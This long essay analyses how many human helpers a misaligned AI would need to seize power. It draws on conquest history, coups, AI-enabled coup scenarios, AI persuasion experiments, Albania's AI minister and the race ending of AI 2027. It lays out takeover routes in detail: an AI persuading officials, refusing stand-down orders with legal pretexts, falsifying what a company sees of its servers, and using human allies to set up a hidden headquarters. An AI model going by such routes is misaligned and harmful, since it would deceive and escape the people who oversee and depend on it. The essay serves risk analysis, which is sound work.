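In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century to argue that a small AI could take over a much larger world with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and, just over two years later, took Tenochtitlán, the capital of an empire of several million people.

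Cortés depended on local allies, who numbered between 80,000 and 200,000 by the final assault, compared with about 1,000 Spanish troops. The allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. They helped willingly but were wrong about what they were helping to achieve, since the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

The conquistadors also used figureheads. Cortés held the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him, until its people rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers, captured the Inca emperor and gave orders through him. A later puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion. A figurehead was useful only while he cooperated and his people obeyed him.

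Critics of the essay objected that smallpox, more than Spanish skill, had defeated the American empires. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had first entered the capital, that it killed his allies too, and that it played no part in the conquests of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He also argued that the Spaniards would have been heavily outnumbered even if disease had killed 90% of their opponents. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its strength could fall by far more than 90%. Albuquerque's conquests support Kokotajlo's argument better, although Albuquerque wanted only to hold ports, which takes fewer people than governing an empire.

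Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The dispute about disease matters a great deal for how large an advantage an AI would need, but much less for how many helpers it would need, because on either account Cortés relied on tens of thousands of helpers.

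Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats a faction without them, rather than one in which robots fight humans. By the end, the advisers have somehow become the real rulers. He also concedes that Cortés and Pizarro may have won audiences with emperors partly because they claimed to represent a large state. An AI with no country behind it would lack that advantage unless a human envoy supplied it.

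British India shows what happens after a conquest. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service, which held the senior government posts, had about 1,000 members, nearly all of them British. India had almost 300 million people, about a fifth of them under local princes whom the British supervised. Hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, tax collectors and policemen did the daily work, and about two-thirds of the army's soldiers were Indian.

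The British had already learned how much they depended on these people. Much of the Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the British needed more than a year, reinforcements from overseas and the help of loyal Indian regiments to defeat the rebellion. Afterwards, they raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept most of the artillery under British control.

An AI might have replaced the thousand senior officials fairly easily, since much of their work was reading reports and writing orders. It might also have replaced many of the clerks. But it would still have needed the soldiers, who were the ones who rebelled.

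### How few people can start a coup

A coup starts inside a state that already has soldiers and officials, so the plotters don't have to recruit their own army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some took just a few battalions, perhaps two or three thousand soldiers, because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The count comes from a data set by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, which contains about as many failed attempts.

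Whether other forces intervene depends largely on who they think will win. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to guess which side the rest will take. Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying in barracks. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining is worthwhile when

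$$p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 75\%.$$

An officer who dislikes the plotters might join if success looks 80% likely, while one who admires them might stay in barracks if it looks only 50% likely. Plotters can therefore win by making success look certain, without persuading anyone that they ought to rule, which is why they so often seize the radio station first.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI system for advice. Plotters hack the system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. A misaligned AI adviser could send the same message without any human plotters.

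Such a message might help an AI hold power for the first night, but probably not for the first month. In March 1920, a brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin, the German government fled, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Most of the army stayed neutral, as coup plotters hope. But senior officials would not carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. About 5,000 men were enough to seize the capital, but governing would have required the cooperation of most of the civil service and a large part of the workforce.

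### Replacing the people who could refuse

Forethought argues that AI could remove the obstacle that defeated Kapp. Even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did their jobs, the workforce could be loyal to one person, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

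The report describes three ways for a small group to gain this kind of control. Leaders could openly have AI systems trained to obey them above everyone else. Someone at an AI company could secretly train systems to serve a hidden master, and those systems could pass on that loyalty when they help build their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to hack an army's machines or quickly build their own weapons.

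Forethought is mainly concerned with people who seize power, but much of its argument also applies to a misaligned AI acting for itself. The AI would benefit just as much if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. Forethought expects this replacement to happen without the AI arranging it, because armies compete with each other and leaders want obedient staff. An AI that could break into military systems could do so without instructions from a human plotter.

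The argument about loyalty applies less well to a misaligned AI. A human plotter has to have the machines trained to be loyal, whereas a misaligned AI already has its own goals. But if the army's drones and the tax office's software come from different developers, they have no obvious reason to serve the same unintended goal. Copies of one model might share a goal, but different models would have to find each other and make a deal. A human ruler would not have this problem if all his systems obeyed him.

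A misaligned AI also holds no political office. Forethought points out that a head of state is often formally the head of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey him. An AI that made the same request for itself would alarm everyone. It could instead encourage a president to ask, if it expected to control the president's decisions or take over the robots later.

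Forethought briefly considers a case like this, in which people stage a coup with AI systems that are secretly misaligned. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves. The coup leader would then have been a very useful human helper, supplying the office, the public face and the order to automate the army. He would have known that he was helping a coup, but not that it would put the AI systems in power.

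Some of Forethought's remedies would work against both dangers. It recommends buying military AI from several independent developers, fitting autonomous weapons with off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement, and leaving junior officers in charge of small groups of machines. If each officer commanded 50 machines, an order to a force of 10,000 would have to pass through 200 officers, any of whom could refuse. That would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, as long as the machines waited for their officers' orders.

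Another remedy could make a misaligned AI more dangerous. Forethought wants military AI to judge for itself whether an order is legal, and sometimes to refuse even when a commander insists, so that a president can't use robots in a coup. A misaligned AI could use this discretion to refuse an order to stand down and give a convincing legal reason. Being able to shut the AI down is therefore at least as important as training it to judge whether orders are legal.

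### Armies and ministries in 2026

None of this has happened yet. Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and that two of its three routes also require AI to be widely deployed in governments and armies.

Machines now do much of the killing in war, but people still direct them. By 2025, drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, according to most estimates. In late 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, but operators steered the machines remotely and other people armed, launched and repaired them. If jamming cuts the radio link, some drones can track a target by themselves for the last stretch, which automates the aiming but not the decision to attack. Ukraine also remained short of infantry, because drones can make ground deadly to cross but are much worse at holding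 it.

Government offices have given AI more of their paperwork, usually while keeping their staff. Actualno's *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект* reports that Albania has begun testing AI modules in the legal departments of its public administration. Prime Minister Edi Rama plans to extend the modules to all levels and to make AI training compulsory for civil servants, which suggests he expects to keep employing them.

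Surveillance is probably the part of government where software could replace the most people soonest. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers, together about one in every 60 people in the country. Many of them opened letters, listened to phone calls or reported on colleagues. An AI could do much of this work wherever people communicate electronically.

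Watching people doesn't make them obey. The Stasi had known about the protests in Leipzig for weeks when, on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 demonstrators marched through the city past thousands of police and soldiers. The security forces let them through because the government depended on local commanders to use force, and they were unwilling to do so.

Whether robots could replace those people depends on what the AI is trying to do. Keeping a crowd away from a data centre might take only armed drones, which are cheap and already made in very large numbers. Governing the crowd takes officers who can search a building, separate two neighbours in a fight or find out who hasn't paid a tax. If humanoid robots replaced officers one for one, a country with 150,000 police would need nearly three times as many robots as exist worldwide. An AI that relied on force could therefore hold a few sites long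 before it could run a country without human police.

Force also works partly by threat. A small number of machines can control a large population if people believe resistance is hopeless, just as a few battalions can win a coup. But this belief can collapse within days, as it did in East Germany.

### Winning consent by persuasion

Legitimacy can't be automated, because only people can believe that an order is legitimate. Machines can replace a police officer's labour but not that belief. An AI that didn't want to rely on force could try to win people's consent, or it could act through somebody whose authority they already accepted.

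*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether an AI could win people over. In three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

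Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI moved opinion by about 13.9 points, talking to the debaters by 8.3, and talking to fundraising canvassers by 6.9. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. None of the 275 human persuaders was clearly better than the AI.

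The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

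A fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

These are large effects for short conversations, but a takeover would require people to do much more than give pennies to a popular charity. Nobody in the study had to break an oath, risk prison or accept a new ruler. The participants had also signed up for a paid survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it would be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in such a conversation elsewhere.

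The effects also faded. When the team followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

Fading persuasion would be a serious problem for an AI that wanted to stay in power, because legitimacy has to last. The fading would hardly matter on the first night of a coup, when a commander has to decide within hours whether to leave barracks. An AI could also keep talking to people, though the study doesn't show whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or stop working.

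An AI might gain more from persuading one powerful person than from shifting a population's average opinion. If one minister's signature is enough to direct thousands of officials, the AI needs to persuade only the minister, whom it might advise every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers and note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, so their experiment might understate an adviser's influence. But a minister also has colleagues, rivals and other advisers who would argue back, while the people in the study heard only one side.

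Some people say they would accept AI in government without any persuasion. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey, 51% supported giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm, although 69% of British respondents opposed the idea. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and respondents had little experience of such systems. Their answers may also reflect irritation with politicians more than trust in machines. People who would give an algorithm a few seats might still refuse to obey it if they could no longer vote it out.

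### Albania's AI minister

An AI that borrows legitimacy from an office may need to do much less persuading. Albania has come closest to putting an AI in office. Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI called Diella "minister of state for artificial intelligence" in the cabinet that parliament approved in September 2025. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Rama gave it a role in public procurement, where corruption is a long-standing problem.

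Diella's title brought it very little power. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that a year later Diella had no ministry, staff or budget of its own. An investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found its role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency said the team had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described Diella as a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

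Diella shows that a popularly elected leader can put an AI's name on a list of ministers and get a parliament to approve the list. It is poor evidence that officials will obey an AI, since it doesn't seem to have given them any orders. All of Diella's authority came from Rama, and he or a successor could withdraw it.

The appointment also left nobody clearly accountable. According to ABC Color, the government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to settle the question. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They suspect its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and its director is under house arrest.

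Diella's critics think the AI gives political cover to people, the reverse of the role a human helper would fill in an AI takeover. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. That goes further than the reported evidence, since ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella's own platform for the alleged fraud. Rama, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

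This kind of cover could help a misaligned AI even if corrupt people used it first. Once officials can answer every complaint by saying the system decided, the public has less reason to ask who really made the decision. An AI that had started making the decisions itself would then attract little attention.

Rama has made some concessions to his critics. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement, and has promised that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. He expects them to want to do this for a while before they believe the results are fair. If he is right, people accept an AI's decisions when they can check them and find them correct. A misaligned AI could also earn this kind of trust by deciding fairly for years, and people would probably check its decisions less often as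 their trust grew.

### Institutions that stop needing people

An AI might never have to obtain anyone's consent if institutions gradually stopped needing it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power.

Some of people's influence over the economy, the state and culture is deliberate, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest comes from being needed. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses have to produce what people want even if nobody campaigns for it. Governments likewise need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army.

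If AI did this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that used it would outcompete those that held back. Each replacement would make people a little less necessary and weaken their means of objecting. A strike has no effect on a company without workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for the state to protect people's position in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control even if every AI did what its developers intended.

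The change would need many human helpers, but none of them would face a choice like that of the commanders in Leipzig. A manager approves software that answers letters faster, and a general buys drones that save soldiers' lives. Every order is legal and comes from someone in office, so nobody has an obvious moment to refuse. By the time a government gave an order that people would have refused, machines might be carrying out its orders.

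A good objection is that the argument overstates how much citizens' power depends on their being needed. Norway gets a large share of its public revenue from oil and gas, which few people produce, yet its citizens still vote governments out and receive generous public services. Voters in other democracies could likewise tax AI companies, share the proceeds, and keep people in charge of the police, the courts and the army even if machines were cheaper. They could also ask AI systems to warn them when they were losing influence, which nobody could do in earlier economic transformations.

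Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to undermine decisions to keep costly human institutions, since a country that kept them might fall behind one that didn't. Many oil-rich countries are dictatorships, but Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil. More importantly, Norway still needs people for nearly everything except its oil revenue. A Norwegian government that lost an election and refused to leave would have to find officials and soldiers willing to keep serving it. If machines did those jobs, voters would have to rely on the machines to refuse.

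## Whether a few helpers would be enough, and when none would be needed

Machines might replace most officials, soldiers and electricians long before they could replace all of them. An AI that wanted power would then need fewer people than any government needs today, perhaps few enough to recruit one at a time. People who worry about this reason roughly as follows:

1. As machines take over the work in a role, the role needs fewer people.
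2. One person can fill several roles.
3. Some of the people who could fill the remaining roles would do so willingly, for pay, because an AI had deceived them, or under threat.
4. Therefore, at some point before people become unnecessary, a small group would be enough.

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra said this stage would probably matter more to policymakers than the later stage when AIs need no human helpers.

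### How long a small group would be enough

Even if all three premises are true, the period when a small group of helpers would be enough could be too short to matter. Suppose that an AI's infrastructure needs 30 million workers today. If that number halved every year, it would reach 1,000 after about 15 years and take another ten to fall to one, so a small group would be enough for about a decade. If the number fell by 2 million a year instead, it would reach zero after 15 years, and a group of 1,000 would be enough for only about the last four hours.

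Real automation won't follow either path exactly. Steady halving is plausible if each improvement removes a share of the remaining work and the rest keeps getting harder. An abrupt end is plausible if Lee is right that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week.

Better machines have reduced the need for people in some roles more than in others. AI agents already have access that they could once have got only through an employee, and a cloud laboratory can run thousands of tests with few people at the bench. But the workforce behind AI hardware is not shrinking, because companies are building more data centres and power stations as fast as they can find electricians.

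One person can fill several roles, but this doesn't reduce the number of helpers much, because the roles that combine easily need few people. If a takeover needed 40 people to sign papers, hold passwords and occupy offices, and another 100,000 to look after scattered mines and substations, giving all 40 jobs to five people would reduce the total by only 35. It would also make those five much harder to deceive, since someone who rents the building, pays the technicians and holds the passwords can see most of the plan.

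An AI could find helpers more easily if anyone would do than if it needed particular people. Suppose for illustration that one adult in 100,000 would knowingly help an AI take power. There would be nearly 60,000 such people in the world, but we would expect fewer than one among TSMC's 77,000 employees. Sympathisers would therefore be more useful for work that anyone can do, such as renting a house full of computers, than for jobs tied to a particular workplace.

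The argument is fairly convincing for the roles that never needed many people. For the physical work, it depends on machines becoming able to do nearly all of it, then taking years to manage the last fraction of a per cent.

### Four objections

A takeover that needs several roles at once can't go ahead without the one that is hardest to fill. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing, where speeding up one part of a program helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online exchange about AI research, gives the example that if AI is little help with activities that make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. The same limit applies to headcounts, so automating 99% of the work in the invented workforce of 30 million still left 300,000 people.

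This is a good reason not to infer that an AI could do without power workers just because a laboratory runs without people. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a small group could take over, because a takeover doesn't need every role filled at once. An AI might need a commander's cooperation for one night and new chips only years later. The 300,000 also wouldn't have to belong to the group or know about it. Skill in one area can sometimes make up for slowness in another. The exchange gives the example of a researcher who chooses experiments well enough to need fewer of them, and an AI might redesign equipment to need fewer repairs.

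Another objection is that AI may be able to do a job without being widely used for it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Physical machines can take even longer to spread. Lee told Cotra about visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see lunch delivery robots made by a company called Starship. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs, human labour and thin profit margins.

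He also thinks that once somebody has a working humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion affordable ones. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, which relays a Guardian article, quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, as saying more generally that enormous inertia in society slows down deep change.

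Cotra's answer, that AI companies will automate their own industry as soon as they can, is much stronger for computer access than for physical work. Companies can give agents passwords without building factories, and they have already given out a great many. Robots and their parts require factories. Slow deployment therefore prolongs an AI's dependence on workers but does little to delay its access to computers.

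Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that slow deployment might even be more dangerous in some ways, because a single AI could copy itself widely with few other AIs competing for server space. I doubt this, because each copy needs a computer that somebody owns, and in a world that used little AI, a sudden rush to rent servers for AI would look odd.

A more fundamental objection is that an AI able to seize power may not need helpers at all. Planned Obsolescence describes a world in which people get in the way at every stage of AI production. By then, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to. If AI advanced from today's level to that one in a few weeks, it would be pointless to estimate how many helpers a takeover needs.

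AI would probably pass through weaker stages first, though, and human help at those stages could make an attempt succeed that would otherwise fail. Helpers matter mainly because they could make a takeover possible sooner. Even Karnofsky's population of several hundred million AIs would start out on servers that people could switch off. He thinks they would first seek an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run computers and factories. Human allies could buy or rent it, and the authorities might not notice because it would officially be human property. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

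A few dozen people could probably set up such a headquarters. Karnofsky also describes a version without human allies, in which AIs falsify what a company sees of its own servers, so that the AIs seem to be working for the company while they work for themselves. The company then unknowingly provides the headquarters. This is harder to do if the company screens and records the AIs' actions, but not every company does.

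The last objection is that the argument makes takeover look further away than it is. According to the argument, takeover has to wait until the workforce shrinks, but an AI that had seized power with a handful of allies could make everyone else keep working.

This is largely right, but forcing people to work also requires people. If one guard could watch ten workers, a million forced workers would need 100,000 guards, any of whom might change sides. Software could do much of the watching, but it can't yet drag anyone back to a control room. An AI would probably rely more on wages and habit. These workers could still strike, so the AI would have to keep them fairly content, or at least unsure whom to strike against, until machines could replace them.

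### Helpers in the race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed story of an AI takeover. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they keep racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy, but they have since stressed that 2027 was only their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of them explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vague predictions are more likely to come true but less useful for working out what might happen.

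The race ending of *AI 2027* shows who might supply each of the four things that software lacks. The main character is Agent-4, a misaligned model that does research for OpenBrain, a fictional American company. A forum summary describes OpenBrain by this time as a corporation of AIs managed by a shrinking number of increasingly sidelined humans.

OpenBrain supplies the access, since Agent-4 already runs on the company's computers and has the job of designing the next model, Agent-5, which it makes loyal to itself. When staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, a small committee of executives and officials votes to keep using it because they fear that China will overtake them. The committee members are helpers in the broad sense, but none of them wants an AI to take over. The AI stops needing them as gatekeepers around the end of 2027, when Agent-5 is in place and has their trust.

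OpenBrain also supplies the legal and financial standing. It owns the data centres, holds the money and signs the contracts, so the AI never needs a front company. Governments later set aside special economic zones where robots can build factories with little regulation. The AI needs legal and financial standing for as long as courts and contracts matter, which in the story is until 2030.

The president and other officials provide legitimacy. They follow Agent-5's advice because it is good, and they keep their offices throughout. Even in 2030, when the AI's factories have filled the zones, it gets official permission to expand beyond them.

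Ordinary workers build the early robot factories in 2028, and robots take over more and more of the physical work during the next two years. In mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres, as tportal also recounts. By then it no longer needs humans for any of the four services.

Hardly anybody in this story is an ally of the AI. A few dozen people make the decisions that matter, for ordinary reasons such as fear of a rival, trust in a good adviser and the promise of economic growth. Millions more just do their jobs. This is more believable than a secret army of converts, and real events have supported parts of it. For instance, companies have given agents extensive access. But the fictional committee carries on, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models misbehaved.

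The growth in robots is the least supported step. In about two and a half years, robots would have to go from a novelty to replacing the entire human workforce. Going from 50,000 capable robots to 30 million takes about nine doublings, so the number would have to double roughly every three months. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year.

Kokotajlo and colleagues could fairly reply that the AI wouldn't have to start from 50,000 robots, because it could convert existing factories. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity switched to making one robot in place of each vehicle, it would produce 30 million robots in a little over three years. That would be later than in the story, but not absurdly so. But this assumes that the design is ready and the parts are available. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates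 that a single component, the precision reducer (a compact gear in a robot's joints), would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. An AI far cleverer than any engineer might design around such a part, but the argument would then depend on an ability that nobody can test yet.

Epoch AI treats the recent boom in humanoid robots as weak evidence that growth could stay fast, because makers have so far had little reason to invest in highly automated production lines.

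### Forecasts for research and for physical work

The *AI 2027* team has repeatedly moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In January 2026, tportal reported that the team expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was advancing 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

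The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman, roughly, if an AI company would do better with them alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

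METR's assessment of Anthropic did the most to change the team's minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. That implies AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$), five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had produced a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

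This relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues also use other methods. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. But these methods also rely on information from Anthropic, so they aren't independent checks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that nearly all evidence on the automation of AI research comes from the patchy information companies choose to release.

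Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are taking it too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other forecasters have used different milestones. Cotra forecast when AIs will reach adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research and in AI production. Ryan Greenblatt compares two of her medians with his own in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His milestone for physical work is more demanding than hers because it also covers winning wars. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) runs a simple model many times with different assumptions, and most runs reach 99% automation in the early to mid-2030s. At the slow end, Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, expected AI to need about 20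 years to automate all remote work.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close by the end of 2028 |
| AI research parity | Cotra, early 2026 | Median early 2030 |
| AI research parity | Redwood Research, early 2026 | Median early 2031 |
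| 99% of AI research automated | METR, February 2026 | About 2032 |
| All remote work automated | Erdil, 2025 | Median about 2045 |
| AI production parity | Cotra, early 2026 | Median mid-2032 |
| Parity in AI production and war | Redwood Research, early 2026 | Median late 2034 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra, 2026 | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Lee, 2026 | Median about 2076; under 10% by 2046; 10% to 20% never |

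The forecasts by Lifland's team assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Cotra's and Greenblatt's medians for research predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, and either may since have moved closer to 2027.

Cotra's dates don't fit together perfectly. She told Lee there was a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, or by 2036, but her median for production parity is mid-2032. At parity, AIs could run the industry to some extent without help. Her strict definition of self-sufficiency may explain part of the gap. She may also have changed her mind between the two forecasts.

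Greenblatt warns that subtracting one median from another overstates the gap between milestones, so people may remain necessary for physical work for less than the roughly two and a half years that the medians imply after AIs take over research. For example, automating research might have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, with the same chances for automating physical work afterwards. The median for research would be one year, but the median for finishing both would be 11 years, because the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%. The medians would be ten years apart, even though the physical stage would probably take only one. Greenblatt's own medians for AI research parity and for an AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the actual gap to be about half that.

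These forecasters disagree less about the order of events than about the dates, and most expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the physical transformation into three stages. First AIs direct human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. If there is a period when a small group of helpers would be enough, it would come near the end of the first stage. Lee thinks AIs could start directing people a decade or more before robots can do everything.

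Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly success at mental work would lead to success at physical work. Cotra expects AIs that have taken over research to learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, including the skills of miners, electrical engineers and chip makers. She thinks automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to operate. Lee thinks those steps are most of the difficulty. He points out that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and that it was very hard to predict how long the company would need to reach 99.99%.

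Greenblatt's experience with AI coders gives some support to Lee. In early 2026, he had AIs work almost unaided on two very large software projects, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. Software is easy to test, so the AIs could notice their mistakes and try again. They did much worse where results were hard to check or the task needed judgement. Power grids and chip factories are terrible places to learn by trial and error. Rapid progress in coding is therefore a poor guide to progress in repairing electrical transformers, though this doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, which relies on AIs learning from fewer mistakes.

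I think the forecasts for research deserve to be taken seriously, even though they shift by years from one season to the next, because they at least extend measured trends. The forecasts for physical self-sufficiency have no measured trend to extend, since nobody has counted how many people the AI production stack needs or recorded whether that number is falling. Cotra's 2036 and Lee's 2076 are therefore both informed guesses.

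A takeover could come before either date. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass a point of no return in 2027. If either happened, AIs would take power years before machines could maintain themselves, even on Cotra's dates.

### Each role in late 2026

In the table below, M marks cells based mainly on measurement or public records, and J marks those based mainly on judgement. The substitutes are possibilities, so they have no mark.

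| Role | People needed now | Possible substitute | State in late 2026 | When people might become unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single physical tasks | One to a few dozen (J) | General-purpose robots | About 54,000 humanoids added since the start of 2025, few of them in factories or warehouses (M) | No separate forecast, but simple errands should come before mines and power grids (J) |
| Keeping AI hardware running | Tens of millions (J) | Robots, after a period of AI-directed human labour | 5 million industrial robots, mostly doing fixed tasks (M) | Mid-2032 to about 2076, or never (J) |
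| Laboratory work | About a dozen per project (J) | Cloud laboratories | Robots tested 29,527 mixtures that GPT-5 had designed, while staff prepared materials and fixed problems (M) | No dated forecast; early work on a new technology would probably need people longest (J) |
| Privileged access | One or a few per system (J) | AI agents with their own permissions | Claude did most of the work, under supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (M, by Anthropic) | Already, for some systems; 2027 to the mid-2030s for most AI research (J) |
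| Legal and financial standing | One director, or several to spread the risk (J) | Companies without human members, or legal personhood for AI | No court seems to have upheld a company without members, and several American states deny AI personhood (M) | Depends on courts and legislatures; no dated forecast (J) |
| Legitimacy and political cover | One person in a high enough office (J) | None, though an AI might persuade people to accept it | AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did, but most of the effect faded within months (M) | Never, for an AI that wants willing obedience (J) |
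| Administration and force | Hundreds of thousands in a country of 50 million (J) | Automated offices, surveillance and armed robots | Drones cause most casualties in Ukraine, with people operating them (M, from estimates) | Late 2034 on Greenblatt's median for war; no dated forecast for policing (J) |
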